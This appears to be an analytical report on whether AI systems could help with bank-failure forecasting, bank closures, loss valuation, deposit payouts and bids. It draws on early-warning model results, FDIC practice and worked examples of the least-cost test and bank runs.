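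Nobody knows what would have happened if officials had rescued Lehman, let SVB's large depositors take a loss, or put Credit Suisse through its resolution plan. An AI system that learned from these cases would have the same gap, because the data contain only the results of what officials did. A choice that worked in one crisis may also be a bad example for another. Sweden's guarantee of its banks' debts worked in 1992. On 30 September 2008 the Irish government similarly guaranteed nearly everything its main banks owed, but their losses turned out to be far larger than officials had believed. The state put about €64 billion into the banks and needed an international rescue itself in 2010.

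## Predicting which banks will fail

When the Irish government guaranteed its banks, it had no good estimate of what they would lose. Knowing which banks are likely to fail, and how soon, would help with almost every later decision in a crisis. Economists have built statistical models to predict this since the 1970s. Forecasting also has more data than any other part of crisis work, which makes it a natural first task to consider delegating to an AI system.

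### How an early-warning model works

An early-warning model starts from a table of past cases. In a model of individual banks, each row covers one bank in one year. The columns hold inputs such as the bank's capital (its equity as a share of assets), profit, types of funding and growth rate. Some models add market prices, though most small banks have no traded shares. Another column, the label, records whether the bank failed within a set period, such as the following year.

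A program then finds the weights on the inputs that best fit the labels. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Failing Banks*, use a formula of this kind:

chance of failure = a + b₁ × insolvency risk + b₂ × noncore funding + b₃ × (insolvency risk × noncore funding) + b₄ × asset growth + b₅ × economic conditions

For banks since 1959, the model measures insolvency risk by net income as a share of assets, with a lower figure meaning higher risk. Noncore funding consists of fixed-term deposits and wholesale borrowing. It costs more than ordinary current accounts, and banks often turn to it as their condition worsens. The third term accounts for the added risk when a bank is both losing money and dependent on expensive funding. Asset growth, economic growth and inflation are measured over the previous three years. The model also includes the bank's age. For a new case, the formula gives a probability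 of failure, such as 0.03, or 3 percent. Machine-learning methods replace the fixed formula, for instance by averaging hundreds of decision trees that each sort banks through a series of yes-or-no questions.

The authority still needs a threshold to turn the number into an alarm. If the threshold is 2 percent, the bank at 3 percent sets off an alarm. The alarm is true if the bank fails within the year and false if it survives.

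To compare models without picking a threshold, researchers plot the share of failures each model catches against the share of surviving banks it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. This plot is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen failed bank a higher risk than a randomly chosen surviving one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

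A model can score well by fitting the quirks of the cases it was built on, so its score on cases it has not yet seen, called the out-of-sample score, matters more. Correia and colleagues fitted their model to the first ten years of data, predicted failures after that point, then added another year of data and repeated the process.

### How well simple models rank single banks

*Failing Banks* covers about 37,000 American banks between 1863 and 2024, with a gap in the 1940s and 1950s. More than 5,000 of them failed. The out-of-sample AUC depends on the era and on how far ahead the model looks:

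| Period | Failure within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1863–1934 | 0.851 | 0.810 | 0.775 |
| 1959–2024 | 0.945 | 0.869 | 0.805 |

The scores are high because most failing banks decline slowly. In the modern data, the share of loans that borrowers have stopped repaying rises by 10 percentage points over the five years before a failure. Rapid growth usually comes before that. Net income and the bank's age are enough for a one-year AUC of 0.942, so the other inputs add almost nothing at that range. A more sophisticated method could hardly improve the ranking a year ahead, though it has more room to do so at five years. Some of the evidence for such methods is thin. *Enhancing Bankruptcy Prediction of Banks through Advanced Machine Learning Techniques* (2025) reports accurate predictions from three methods, including random forests, which combine many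 decision trees, but demonstrates them on only five rural banks in Indonesia.

Even a model that ranks banks very well will produce mostly false alarms, because failures are so rare. In the modern data, about 34 banks fail in every 10,000 bank-years (one bank observed for one year). Applying the error rates that Correia and colleagues report to 10,000 bank-years gives these approximate results:

| Threshold | Failures caught, out of 34 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
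| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 32 | 1,435 | 2% |
| 2% | 30 | 548 | 5% |
| 5% | 25 | 149 | 14% |
| 10% | 17 | 40 | 30% |

The researchers measured these error rates on the same data they used to fit the model, so a live system would probably do somewhat worse. The rates also depend on the formula. When the researchers switched to a logit model, a standard alternative that keeps every estimate between 0 and 1, the 1 percent threshold caught 75 percent of failures instead of 93 percent, and flagged 2.4 percent of survivors instead of 14.4 percent. The two formulas rank banks about equally well, but an authority that switched models and kept its old threshold would unintentionally change its balance between missed failures and false alarms.

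### Models against examiners

A fair test of a model compares it with the people who do the job now. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, had access to the confidential grades that US examiners give banks, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Their data cover around 10,000 banks from 2000 to 2023, of which about 550 failed. They compared the grades with a model that uses only banks' published accounts, and the out-of-sample AUCs were:

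| When the bank fails | Examiners' grades | Accounts | Both combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within 1 year | 0.960 | 0.936 | 0.957 |
| In 2 to 3 years | 0.762 | 0.832 | 0.858 |
| In 4 to 5 years | 0.656 | 0.778 | 0.790 |

Examiners do slightly better in the final year. They see loan files and question managers, and Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a summary of two papers on supervision, says examiners add insight that is not in public data. But supervisors usually also decide when to close a bank, so a grade of 5 is partly a forecast of their own decision.

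Further ahead, the accounts are more informative, mainly because of loan growth, which alone scores 0.738 at four to five years. Banks with the fastest-growing loans were the most likely to fail within five years, but their grades were only slightly worse than those of slower-growing banks. In *Supervising Failing Banks*, slides for a February 2026 conference, Correia, Luck and Verner call the grades "reactive, rather than proactive". Examiners may underestimate the risk, or they may be reluctant to restrain a bank that still looks healthy because of the economic and political consequences. That reluctance would not affect a model's predictions, and these results are good evidence for using a model to decide which banks to examine more closely years before they might fail.

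The model's accuracy is weaker evidence for replacing examiners, because they help to produce the accounts it uses. Banks often correct their filed figures after an examination. According to Correia and colleagues, these corrections can explain up to half of the fall in a failing bank's reported capital over its last five years. When they ran a simpler version of the model on accounts that excluded the corrections, its one-year score fell only slightly, from 0.933 to 0.929. But a bank that expects an examination may report more honestly in the first place. If an authority cut back on examinations because the model worked so well, the accounts the model uses could become less accurate.

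SVB had a grade of 2 and would have been a hard case for a model too. American Banker's *Banks most at risk of failing share these three red flags* reports that SVB's assets more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2022, while Signature's nearly tripled and First Republic's more than doubled. That growth was a warning sign. But SVB reported a profit for 2022, because the fall in value of most of its bonds did not count against income, and it relied mainly on current accounts rather than fixed-term deposits. It probably looked fairly safe on these two inputs, which matter most a year ahead.

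Failures that involve a run are also rare in modern data. *Failing Banks* tests separately for failures in which deposits fell by more than 7.5 percent after the bank's last report, and its data include fewer than a hundred of these since 1993. The model ranks them well, with an AUC of 0.922. But even when the threshold is so high that the model catches only a tenth of these failures, just 7 percent of its alarms are correct. Some of the other alarms may have been for banks that failed without a run.

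### Forecasting a crisis of the whole system

In models that predict system-wide crises, each row of the table is a country in a given year, and the usual inputs are growth in credit and asset prices. Correia and colleagues put the typical in-sample AUC of these models, measured on the data researchers used to build them, at 0.65 to 0.75.

Evidence is mixed on whether machine learning predicts financial crises better than simpler statistical models. It might, because a credit boom may be dangerous only in combination with other conditions that a simple formula misses. Beutel, List and von Schweinitz (2019), in *Does Machine Learning Help Us Predict Banking Crises?*, compared several methods on advanced economies over about 45 years. Machine learning often fitted past crises very closely, but logit regression did better out of sample. Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues (2020), in *Credit Growth,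 the Yield Curve and Financial Crisis Prediction*, used data from 17 countries from 1870 to 2016 and found that most machine-learning models did better than logit out of sample. The two studies cover different periods and test their models differently, and crises are so rare that a few of them can change which method does better. Both studies found that rapid credit growth is among the best warning signs.

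Forecasts for individual banks can also be combined to forecast the overall failure rate. Correia and colleagues averaged their model's out-of-sample estimates across all banks, and this average explained 81 percent of the year-to-year variation in the US failure rate between 1970 and 2024. For 1874 to 1934, it explained 38 percent and underestimated the wave of failures in the Great Depression.

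The modern figure is impressive, but it covers essentially two waves of failures, one in the 1980s and one after 2008. Failures in the later wave peaked in 2010, so a model could forecast most of them from accounts that banks filed after the 2008 panic. The data also leave out investment banks such as Lehman. A good forecast of how many small banks will close next year helps a deposit insurer plan its staff and cash, but a central bank could not have used it to foresee the crisis of September 2008.

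### A worked example of false alarms

Danielsson and Uthemann take their figure of one crisis year in 43 from a database that the economists Luc Laeven and Fabian Valencia maintain. At that rate, 1,000 country-years (25 countries over 40 years, say) contain about 23 crises and 977 calm years. Suppose a model gives an alarm before 80 percent of the crises and in 10 percent of the calm years. These illustrative rates are generous, because a model that achieved them would have an AUC of roughly 0.85 or more, well above the published range.

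- True alarms: 80 percent of 23, or about 18
- False alarms: 10 percent of 977, or about 98
- Share of alarms that are right: 18 out of 116, or about one in six

Halving the false-alarm rate to 5 percent still leaves 49 false alarms, and fewer than one in three alarms is correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the model could raise false alarms in no more than about 2 percent of calm years.

Some of these false alarms could still have been useful to an authority. An alarm raised three years before a crisis counts as false if the label covers only one year. The value of an alarm with a one-in-six chance of being right depends on what the authority does next. It could easily justify asking banks for more data. Telling every bank in the country to cut its lending would be much harder to defend, since five times out of six there would have been no crisis to prevent.

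### Why more data may not help

Thousands of banks have failed in the United States alone, under several sets of laws and in both strong and weak economies. Systemic crises are far rarer, and they tend to cluster. The 2008 crisis hit many countries at once, largely for the same reasons, so counting each country as a separate case overstates the amount of evidence.

The inputs that matter also change between crises. Before 2008, banks and investors packaged risky American home loans into complex bonds, and banks kept the safest and riskiest slices, whose risks their models measured poorly. Danielsson and Uthemann call this source of risk "obvious after the event but practically impossible to discover before". No authority could see the whole market, partly because each one collected data for its own purposes and shared little. A model cannot use variables that are missing from its data. More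 powerful software could search many more variables, but with so few crises, it would also find many that moved before past crises only by coincidence.

Hindsight also affects the published scores. Even if a researcher trains a model only on data through 2006, she may include credit growth among the inputs because she knows it mattered in 2008. The problem is smaller in *Failing Banks*, whose inputs are basic accounting ratios.

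Intervention distorts the labels too. If a supervisor acts on an alarm and the bank recovers, the data count the bank as a survivor and the alarm as false, even if the alarm saved the bank. Correia and colleagues also exclude from their failures any bank that the FDIC kept open with financial help, though they report that including these banks doesn't change their findings. Deposit insurance and emergency loans prevent some runs, so most banks that fail today have large losses, and a model has few examples of runs destroying sound banks.

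The label even depends on which examiner visits, so two banks with the same balance sheet could end up with different labels. Some state-chartered banks alternate between federal and state examiners, and the federal ones are stricter. Correia and colleagues used this rotation as a natural experiment and found that stricter supervision early in the 2008 crisis raised a bank's chance of failing during the crisis by 3.2 percentage points, when the average chance was 3.4 percent.

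A revised version of *Supervising Failing Banks* concludes that failures typically result from supervisors' decisions to close a bank, based on accounts that supervision helped shape. An early-warning model is thus partly a model of what supervisors usually do. Supervisors' delays may make the model look more accurate, because a bank that stays open long after it becomes insolvent is easy to identify. If an authority let such a model decide closures, the model would tend to repeat past practice, including the late closures that supporters of delegation want to avoid.

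### Language models and outcomes they already know

Supporters of general-purpose AI systems reply that these do not depend on labelled cases alone. A language model's training text includes economic theory, accounting manuals and histories of past panics. From these, it could infer that a bank with long-term bonds and large uninsured depositors is in danger when interest rates rise, even if no bank in the records had failed that way. Some analysts made this argument about SVB before it failed. The reply is a good one because statistical models are weakest in situations with few precedents.

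Language models have already helped to ease the shortage of data. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, used them to search old American newspapers and identified 3,984 runs on individual banks between 1863 and 1934. The results matched about 95 percent of cases in four check samples. Earlier records covered mainly banks that failed, so they missed the many banks that survived a run. The new data show that weak banks were more likely to suffer runs, but that strong banks suffered them too, often after bad news about other banks or the economy. Weak accounts therefore predict runs less well than they predict failures. The language models found past events in text rather than forecasting new ones, and a person can check each event against the newspaper.

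Testing whether a language model can forecast is much harder, because of the look-ahead bias that Cook mentioned in her speech. A researcher who gives a model SVB's 2021 accounts and asks for a risk estimate cannot tell whether it has analysed the accounts or recognised the bank and recalled its collapse. In *The Memorization Problem* (2025), Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found that language models could recall exact past values of major economic indicators. Telling the models to ignore anything after a certain date did not solve the problem, and removing names did not reliably help, because the models could often still identify the company. SVB would be easy to identify without its name, because hardly any other large Californian bank served start-ups and relied so heavily on uninsured deposits.

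The leak can be hard to notice. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, asked a model to predict companies' risks from earnings calls held in late 2019, and some of its answers pointed to the pandemic. A model in a banking test could similarly give extra weight to uninsured deposits only because so many articles after March 2023 discussed them. Its reasoning would look sensible, but its predictions would be wrong if the next crisis had a different cause.

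Researchers can reduce leakage by training a model only on text from before a given date. He, Lv and colleagues did this in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), and their models used news to predict the next day's share prices about as well as a much larger model without the restriction. Leakage apparently mattered little there, but a model is more likely to have memorized a famous bank failure than a day's share price. A model restricted to text from before 2007 would also have far less to learn from than the systems an authority would want to use. Researchers can instead test models on invented banks, which removes the leakage, but then the right answer is only what the person who wrote the case believes would happen.

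The cleanest test is to record a model's forecasts now and wait to see whether they come true. This could take years for single banks, as no American bank failed in 2021 or 2022, and decades for systemic crises. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has 38 members. If each had a crisis in one year out of 43 on average, there would be fewer than one a year across the whole group, with long gaps and then several at once. An authority could start keeping such records immediately, at little cost, but it should not expect them to settle the question soon.

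### From a forecast to a decision

Suppose an authority had a model whose probabilities it trusted. It would still have to choose a threshold, and that choice depends on what happens after the alarm. Let B be the benefit of acting on a bank that would otherwise fail, and H the harm of acting on one that would have survived. If p is the chance of failure, acting is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × H, or p > H ÷ (B + H).

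If an extra examination costs $100,000 and finding a failing bank early saves $20 million, an examination is worthwhile once the probability of failure exceeds about 0.5 percent, so the authority should accept many false alarms. The threshold for closing a bank is 50 percent if closing a sound bank does as much harm as closing a failing one early prevents. The dollar figures are invented, but the comparison shows why a model can be good enough for one decision and far too weak for another. A supervisor could reasonably let a model put banks on the examination list automatically, because a false alarm would lead only to an unnecessary examination. Automatic listing would also have made it harder to delay in a case like SVB's.

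The model cannot supply B and H for a closure. These include losses to the guarantee fund, shareholders and local businesses that borrow from the bank, and someone has to decide how much each loss counts. The forecast also depends on the authorities behaving roughly as they did in the past. It gives the chance that a bank will fail, but not how much that chance would fall if the supervisor demanded more capital or the central bank offered a loan. Banks may also change their behaviour once they know which ratios trigger a warning. A bank with a 30 percent chance of failure will probably survive, but if the authority closes it, nobody will find out whether it would have.

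## Closing a failed bank and repaying depositors

Two American banks failed in 2025, both on a Friday. Illinois regulators closed Pulaski Savings Bank in Chicago in January, and the federal agency that supervises national banks closed the Santa Anna National Bank in Texas in June. The FDIC became the receiver for both, taking them over to wind them up. It transferred deposits from each to another bank in the same state, and insured depositors had access to their money within one business day, according to the FDIC's *Annual Report 2025*.

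Closing a failed bank follows a set order. An authority decides to close the bank. The deposit guarantor values the assets, works out how much of each customer's balance is insured, invites bids and compares their cost with the cost of liquidation. Then it pays depositors or moves their accounts to a buyer. When a bank declines slowly, the guarantor can start on the middle steps weeks or months before the closing date.

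Many deposit insurers handle only the end of this sequence. *Sibling Rivalry in the Financial Safety Net*, a technical note for the International Monetary Fund (Arda and Nolte, 2025), counts 74 public deposit insurers that are separate bodies. Sixty of them do no more than repay depositors and, in some cases, help pay for a resolution. The FDIC handles nearly all of the sequence, so most of the examples here are American.

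### The closure rule that Congress passed in 1991

Congress has already delegated part of the closure decision to a formula. Prompt corrective action, the rule it passed after the thrift disaster, sorts banks into five categories by capital and attaches consequences to each. The rule uses several ratios, and a bank's worst ratio determines its category. The table shows only the leverage ratio (core capital as a share of total assets), except in the last row, which uses a different measure.

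| Category | Ratio | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Well capitalized | 5% or more | No restrictions |
| Adequately capitalized | 4% to 5% | The bank needs FDIC permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Under 4% | The bank must file a plan to restore its capital, and faces limits on growth and dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Under 3% | The supervisor must add a stronger measure, such as making the bank sell shares or replace its managers |
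| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% or less | The supervisor must appoint a receiver or conservator within 90 days, unless it and the FDIC agree on another course and document why |

The last row is close to the level of delegation where a system acts unless someone vetoes it. Closure is the default, and officials who want to wait have to agree with each other and put their reasons in writing. They can extend the delay, but after roughly a year the exceptions become very narrow. Congress wrote the 2 percent floor into the statute, so supervisors cannot lower it the way the Bank Board lowered its minimum in the 1980s.

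A bank with assets of 100 and debts of 98 can repay everyone. If supervisors closed every failing bank at that point, and its accounts were accurate, the insurance fund would lose almost nothing. In practice, it loses much more. The FDIC estimates that the two banks that failed in 2024, which had reported combined assets of $6.0 billion, cost its fund $0.8 billion, or 13 percent of those assets. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that every bank that had gone through prompt corrective action since 2008 and then failed had cost the fund money. Relative to assets, these losses were about as large as those at failed banks that had not gone through the process.

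The rule probably did more good at banks that survived. Most regulators told GAO that the rule encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly. Banks raised their capital ratios in the early 1990s as the rule took effect, though a recovering economy helped them. GAO suggested that regulators consider adding triggers other than capital.

### How a bank can fail with enough capital on paper

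Crossing the threshold triggers action automatically, but the figure measured against it depends on human judgment. A bank records a loss on a loan once its managers, auditors or examiners accept that the borrower is unlikely to pay. Banks often correct their figures only after an examination, so a late examination can delay the action.

Accounting rules let banks leave out some losses. A bank that intends to keep a bond until it matures can record it at roughly what it paid, even if the bond would now sell for less. At the end of 2022, SVB's bonds in this category were worth about $15 billion less than its accounts showed, nearly as much as its equity. Even so, its reported capital was comfortably above the minimum.

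Signature, also well capitalized, ran out of cash. Banks report capital every quarter, but deposits can leave much faster than that. In the runs of 2023, the median bank lost 7 percent of its deposits per day, compared with 1 percent in earlier runs. At 7 percent a day, a bank loses about 30 percent of its deposits in a working week. The daily figures come from the Financial Stability Board, an international group of regulators, and are cited in *Financial Innovation and Digitalisation* (2026), a report by the International Association of Deposit Insurers. Mobile banking may not be the main reason for the faster runs, since the report also cites a European Central Bank study in which online banking only slightly increased extreme outflows.

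The formula fails when a bank's accounts are fraudulent. Pulaski's accounts for September 2024 showed $49.5 million in assets and $42.7 million in deposits, a surplus of $6.8 million. When the bank failed less than four months later, the FDIC expected to lose $28.5 million. If deposits had not changed much, it expected to recover only about $14 million from the bank's assets. At Santa Anna, which had reported assets of $63.8 million, it expected to lose $23.7 million. The FDIC attributes both failures to suspected fraud. A closure system that relied on the same accounts would have classified both banks as solvent. Software that compared loan files with outside records might have flagged suspicious loans earlier, but an examiner would still have had to establish that the loans were false.

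### The case for waiting

The thrift crisis gave forbearance a bad reputation. The economist Linda Schilling partly defends it in "Optimal Forbearance of Bank Resolution", a theoretical model that the Becker Friedman Institute summarises. In her model, forbearance means the amount of withdrawals an authority tolerates during a run before it steps in, a narrower meaning than the word has elsewhere.

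In the model, a bank holds a risky asset and has partly insured depositors. When news about the asset arrives, some depositors withdraw, forcing the bank to sell assets. Once withdrawals pass a threshold, the authority freezes the bank, seizes what is left and divides the proceeds among the remaining depositors. The guarantor makes up any shortfall below the insured amount. The longer the authority waits, the less there is to seize and the more the guarantor pays.

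An authority that cared only about its fund would therefore freeze the bank early. But depositors anticipate the freeze and try to withdraw before it. Suppose the authority acts once 10 percent of deposits have left. A partly insured depositor who expects 12 percent to leave will want her money to be in the first 10 percent. If the threshold were 40 percent, she could wait. Early intervention can thus cause runs on banks that would have been worth keeping open. If insurance coverage is too low, the best policy in the model may be a commitment never to intervene.

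With too much insurance, by contrast, depositors stop paying attention and nobody withdraws, so the bank keeps bad assets that it ought to sell. Schilling treats some runs as useful because they force that sale. She concludes that each threshold has one level of insurance that produces the best outcome, provided the authority can sell assets on market terms. Many combinations therefore work, but the threshold and the level of insurance have to be chosen together.

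None of this excuses regulators' years of delay in closing the thrifts, whose depositors were insured and had little reason to run. The proviso about market terms also matters, because a failing bank's loans often have no market. Even so, the model shows a problem with any automatic closure rule based on withdrawals. Once depositors learned the threshold, they would try to withdraw their money before it was reached, so data from past runs would poorly predict their behavior under the new rule. The agency that programmed the threshold would also control only half of the policy, because in the United States Congress sets the insurance limit.

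### What the assets are worth

Once closure is likely, the guarantor needs to know what the assets would bring in. It can calculate some of this, since government bonds have a market price and a model can estimate repayments on thousands of similar mortgages quite well. For commercial loans, staff and contractors usually examine a sample and apply the result to the rest. They have to judge what a half-built hotel would sell for, whether a borrower has falsified its accounts, and how long to wait for a better price.

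The FDIC keeps revising its loss estimates long after a bank has closed. In 2024 and 2025 it reduced its provisions for losses by a total of $5.7 billion, mainly because it expected to lose less on the banks that had failed in 2023. That reduction equaled about 1 percent of the $532 billion in assets those banks had reported. Its May 2023 cut to the SVB estimate equaled almost 2 percent of that bank's assets. At the end of 2025 the FDIC still held $24.3 billion of assets from failed banks, nearly all of them structured and securitized assets.

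Valuation is nevertheless a good task on which to test AI, because the FDIC eventually finds out what each loan it keeps and liquidates was worth. It could give a model the loan files from past failures, hide the results and compare the model's estimates with those of its own valuers. The test would have gaps, since the FDIC may never learn what loans brought in after a buyer took them, and many of the results it does have come from the property slump after 2008. A language model might also recall what happened to a well-known borrower. Even so, an authority could learn more in a year about a model that values loans than it could in decades about one used to decide on closures.

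### Whose deposits are insured

The guarantor next has to split the deposits into insured and uninsured amounts. The basic calculation is simple. For example, a customer might have $200,000 in a current account and $100,000 in savings, both in her own name, and share a $400,000 account with her husband. The $250,000 limit applies to the combined $300,000 in her name, so $50,000 of it is uninsured. Each spouse's $200,000 share of the joint account falls under a separate $250,000 limit, so that account is fully insured. In total, $650,000 of the couple's $700,000 is insured.

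The difficulty lies in the records. A program has to decide whether J. Smith at one address and Jane A. Smith at another are the same person. Coverage of a trust account depends on how many beneficiaries it has, and the bank may not have an up-to-date list. Brokers and payment apps deposit money for thousands of customers in accounts under their own names, and only the brokers and apps have records of who those customers are. The FDIC has only a short time to process claims from all these depositors, and from businesses, governments and other creditors.

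Large American banks have already automated much of this work. FDIC rules require banks with two million or more deposit accounts to have systems that can calculate each depositor's insured balance within 24 hours of a failure. Insured balances are harder to calculate when money is held through intermediaries. In 2024 Synapse, a firm that kept customer records for apps that placed money in banks, went bankrupt. Its records did not match the banks' records, and the court's trustee estimated that between $65 million and $96 million was missing. No bank had failed, so deposit insurance did not apply, but a deposit insurer could one day have to repay customers using records like these. Faster software would not help if nobody had recorded who owned the money. The insurers who discussed the IADI report at a meeting in February 2026 put access to accurate data ahead of almost everything else.

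### Finding a buyer

A guarantor usually prefers a sale to a payout. If a healthy bank takes over the accounts, customers can keep using their cards and cheques, and the assets tend to hold their value better. Arda and Nolte also expect such transfers to cost deposit insurance funds less than liquidation in most cases.

Software can send invitations to bid, set up an electronic data room and check that bids are complete, but people decide whom to invite, whether to offer the bank whole or in pieces, and how long to wait. The length of the wait mattered in the failed weekend sale of SVB. The authorities involved may also want different things. Arda and Nolte describe a case in which the resolution authority wants to sell, the supervisor worries about the buyer's own health, the central bank has lent the failing bank a lot of money, and the government wants to protect taxpayers. A program could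 rank the bids by price, but it could not decide whose objection should count.

Officials can make some of these judgements before a bank fails. The FDIC (2025) announced that it would start approving investors other than banks before there was anything to sell, with a pilot from January 2026. The pilot includes firms that bid when Republic First Bank failed in 2024 and for Signature's assets in 2023. Once officials have vetted the bidders, they can check on a Friday night whether a firm may bid by looking at a list.

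### The least-cost test, worked through

Suppose a failed bank owes depositors 1,000, of which 800 is insured and 200 is not. Insured and uninsured deposits rank equally, as they do in the United States, and the bank has no other debts. The guarantor expects liquidation of the assets to bring in 850, or 85% of what the bank owes.

If the guarantor liquidates the bank, it pays insured depositors 800 and takes over their claim on the assets. It recovers 85 percent of the 800, or 680, and loses 120. Uninsured depositors get 170 and lose 30.

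Now a buyer offers to take all the deposits and all the assets if the guarantor pays it 110. That is 10 less than the loss in liquidation, so the bid passes the test. With V as the liquidation value of the assets, the general condition is

110 < 800 − 0.8 × V, or V < 862.5.

The arithmetic is simple, but the decision depends on how the assets are valued. If they are worth more than 862.5, liquidation is cheaper and the same bid fails. That threshold is about 1.5 percent above 850, a smaller difference than the revision to the SVB estimate.

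A technical assumption alone can reverse the result. Suppose the guarantor expects to collect 900 from the assets after two years. To find what that is worth today, it has to choose an interest rate. At 3 percent a year the assets are worth 848 and the bid passes, but at 2 percent they are worth 865 and it fails.

More bids can make the margin smaller still. Say a second buyer wants only the insured deposits and will pay 5 for those customers. The guarantor hands over 800 in cash along with the accounts, receives the 5 and liquidates the assets itself. The cost to the guarantor is then:

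| Value of the assets | Liquidation and payout | Sale of insured deposits only | Sale of everything | Cheapest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 840 | 128 | 123 | 110 | Everything |
| 850 | 120 | 115 | 110 | Everything |
| 860 | 112 | 107 | 110 | Insured only |
| 875 | 100 | 95 | 110 | Insured only |

The answer now changes at 856.25, less than 1 percent above the original estimate. Depending on the answer, uninsured depositors either lose nothing or wait for whatever the receiver can pay. In the two failures of 2025, Pulaski's buyer took all deposits, while Santa Anna's took only the insured ones. About $2.4 million of the deposits at Santa Anna was above the insurance limit.

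The ranking of claims also affects which bids the guarantor can accept. In some countries, insured deposits rank ahead of uninsured ones. The guarantor in the example would then recover its full 800 from the 850 and lose nothing, so it would have to reject any bid that required a payment from it.

The test also excludes losses to anyone except the fund. At a value of 875, selling only the insured deposits costs the fund 95 and uninsured depositors 25, a total of 120. Selling everything costs a total of 110 but fails the test. Imposing losses on uninsured depositors does at least limit moral hazard. European law gives authorities several objectives to balance, which the Becker Friedman Institute notes can lead to softer action. An AI system applying the American test would have one number to minimise, but in Europe someone would first have to tell it how much weight to give each objective.

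### Paying depositors

Most of the decisions that require judgement have been made by this stage. In a transfer, the guarantor sends the buyer a file of accounts and balances. In a direct payout, it pays each customer the insured amount, which in the EU it must do within seven working days. Uninsured depositors receive a claim on the remaining assets and are paid as the receiver sells them. In 2025, such depositors received $698,325 from FDIC receiverships in which the buyer had taken only insured deposits.

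If the guarantor pays a depositor too little, it can send the rest when the depositor complains, but if it pays too much, it may have to sue to get the money back. A payment system can therefore pay the clear cases immediately and hold back only the disputed part of the others.

### What deposit guarantors use AI for

IADI's July 2026 report mostly describes what AI and automation could do. They could detect unusual deposit movements, set each bank's insurance premium from current figures, test resolution plans, determine who is eligible for a payout and prepare the payouts. The report does not propose that AI decide when to close a bank.

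The report's one detailed example of AI in use comes from the UK's Financial Services Compensation Scheme (FSCS), which repays bank depositors and handles claims against many other kinds of failed financial firms. Its staff spend most of their processing time gathering evidence. A machine-learning tool searches emails, policy documents and application forms, highlights useful terms, and helps staff work out which product a claim concerns. FSCS is also exploring tools that read handwriting and transcribe phone calls. Claim handlers make every final decision. These claims are more complicated than those for ordinary bank deposits, where calculating the payout hardly needs AI.

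GAO drew on US federal regulators' published inventories of AI uses as of December 2024. The FDIC was using AI to search large collections of documents, look for risks at banks and find patterns that could point to breaches of consumer law. It planned to use AI to extract data from invoices, contracts and credit reports, and was considering using it to score job applicants' essays. None of GAO's examples for the FDIC involved valuing a failed bank, comparing bids or paying depositors. Officials at every regulator that used AI told GAO that AI made no decisions autonomously and was never their only source of information.

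The FDIC has since begun using generative AI. In late 2025 it launched two chatbots for routine tasks and internal research, MeriTalk reports. The FDIC's head of supervision told a congressional subcommittee that staff across the agency would get generative AI tools by the middle of 2026 (Billingsley, 2026, *Innovation at the Speed of Markets*). The FDIC is also automating the intake of loan documents for examinations, according to its annual report. This may matter more for failed banks, because valuers need much the same documents when a bank fails.

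The FDIC's rules for high-impact uses of AI would affect any tool that decided depositors' claims. *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Simon, 2025) requires the agency to assess a high-impact use before it starts, with an independent internal review and the signature of an official who accepts the risk. Executives can waive some safeguards. The FDIC is also considering how people affected by an AI-enabled decision could appeal to a person. A depositor whom an AI tool wrongly classed as uninsured would need that appeal within days.

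Staff cuts add to the pressure to automate. The FDIC's division for resolutions and receiverships shrank from 467 employees to 359 during 2025. In March 2026, the FDIC's inspector general listed readiness for resolutions among the agency's eight main challenges (FDIC OIG, 2026). Two small failures a year do not strain a team of that size, but several large ones in a month would. Software could then do much of the matching and calculating, but the smaller team would have less time to check its output.

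### Splitting the work

A deposit insurer would take little risk by letting software calculate insured balances and release payments in clear cases, because the insurer can check the results before any money moves. A second, separately written program can calculate the balances from the same records for comparison, and staff can recalculate a sample by hand and review the largest accounts. The insurer can also rehearse the process at banks that are still open. Any error these checks miss will affect particular customers, who know their own balances and will complain.

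Comparing bids is just as easy to automate, but the system should report more than the name of the cheapest bid, because the name alone doesn't show how uncertain the result is. It should also report the asset value at which a different bid becomes cheapest. In the worked example, officials would see that this value, 862.5, is close to the estimate of 850 and know to spend the remaining hours on the largest loans.

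Closing the bank is different because it is so hard to reverse. The owners lose their investment, the customers move to other banks, and a court that later finds a mistake can award damages but can hardly restore the bank. Nor can anyone check afterwards whether closing it was the right decision. Prompt corrective action removes some of officials' discretion, but it uses a threshold that Congress chose and any banker can read. A machine-learning model that closed banks on an estimated probability would lack both of those advantages.

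Automatic triggers could play a larger role before that point. A rule could require an independent valuation of a bank's assets, or a test of whether it can borrow against its collateral, whenever its deposits fall quickly or it grows unusually fast. A false alarm would take up some staff time and incur a fee. At Signature, such a test could have shown months before the run that the New York Fed would not accept some of the loans the bank was counting on as collateral.

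## Emergency lending and rescues

An authority can try to keep a bank open by lending it cash to cover a shortage or by adding public money to its capital to cover losses. Both work partly through expectations, because depositors decide whether to withdraw by guessing what the authority and other depositors will do. An AI system that made rescue decisions would therefore influence the depositor behaviour it had to predict.

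### Why a run can be self-fulfilling

Two depositors have 100 each in a bank. The bank's assets will bring in 220 if it holds them until its borrowers repay. If it needs cash now, it has to sell all of them at once, for 120. Each depositor must choose without knowing what the other will do. One depositor's payoffs are:

| | The other waits | The other runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She waits | 110 | 20 |
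| She runs | 100 | 60 |

If both depositors wait, they share the 220. If one runs, the bank sells everything, pays that depositor 100 and has 20 left for the other. If both run, they share the 120. Each does best by doing what the other does, so both waiting and both running are stable outcomes, even though the quality of the bank's loans is the same in each. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard model of this problem in 1983.

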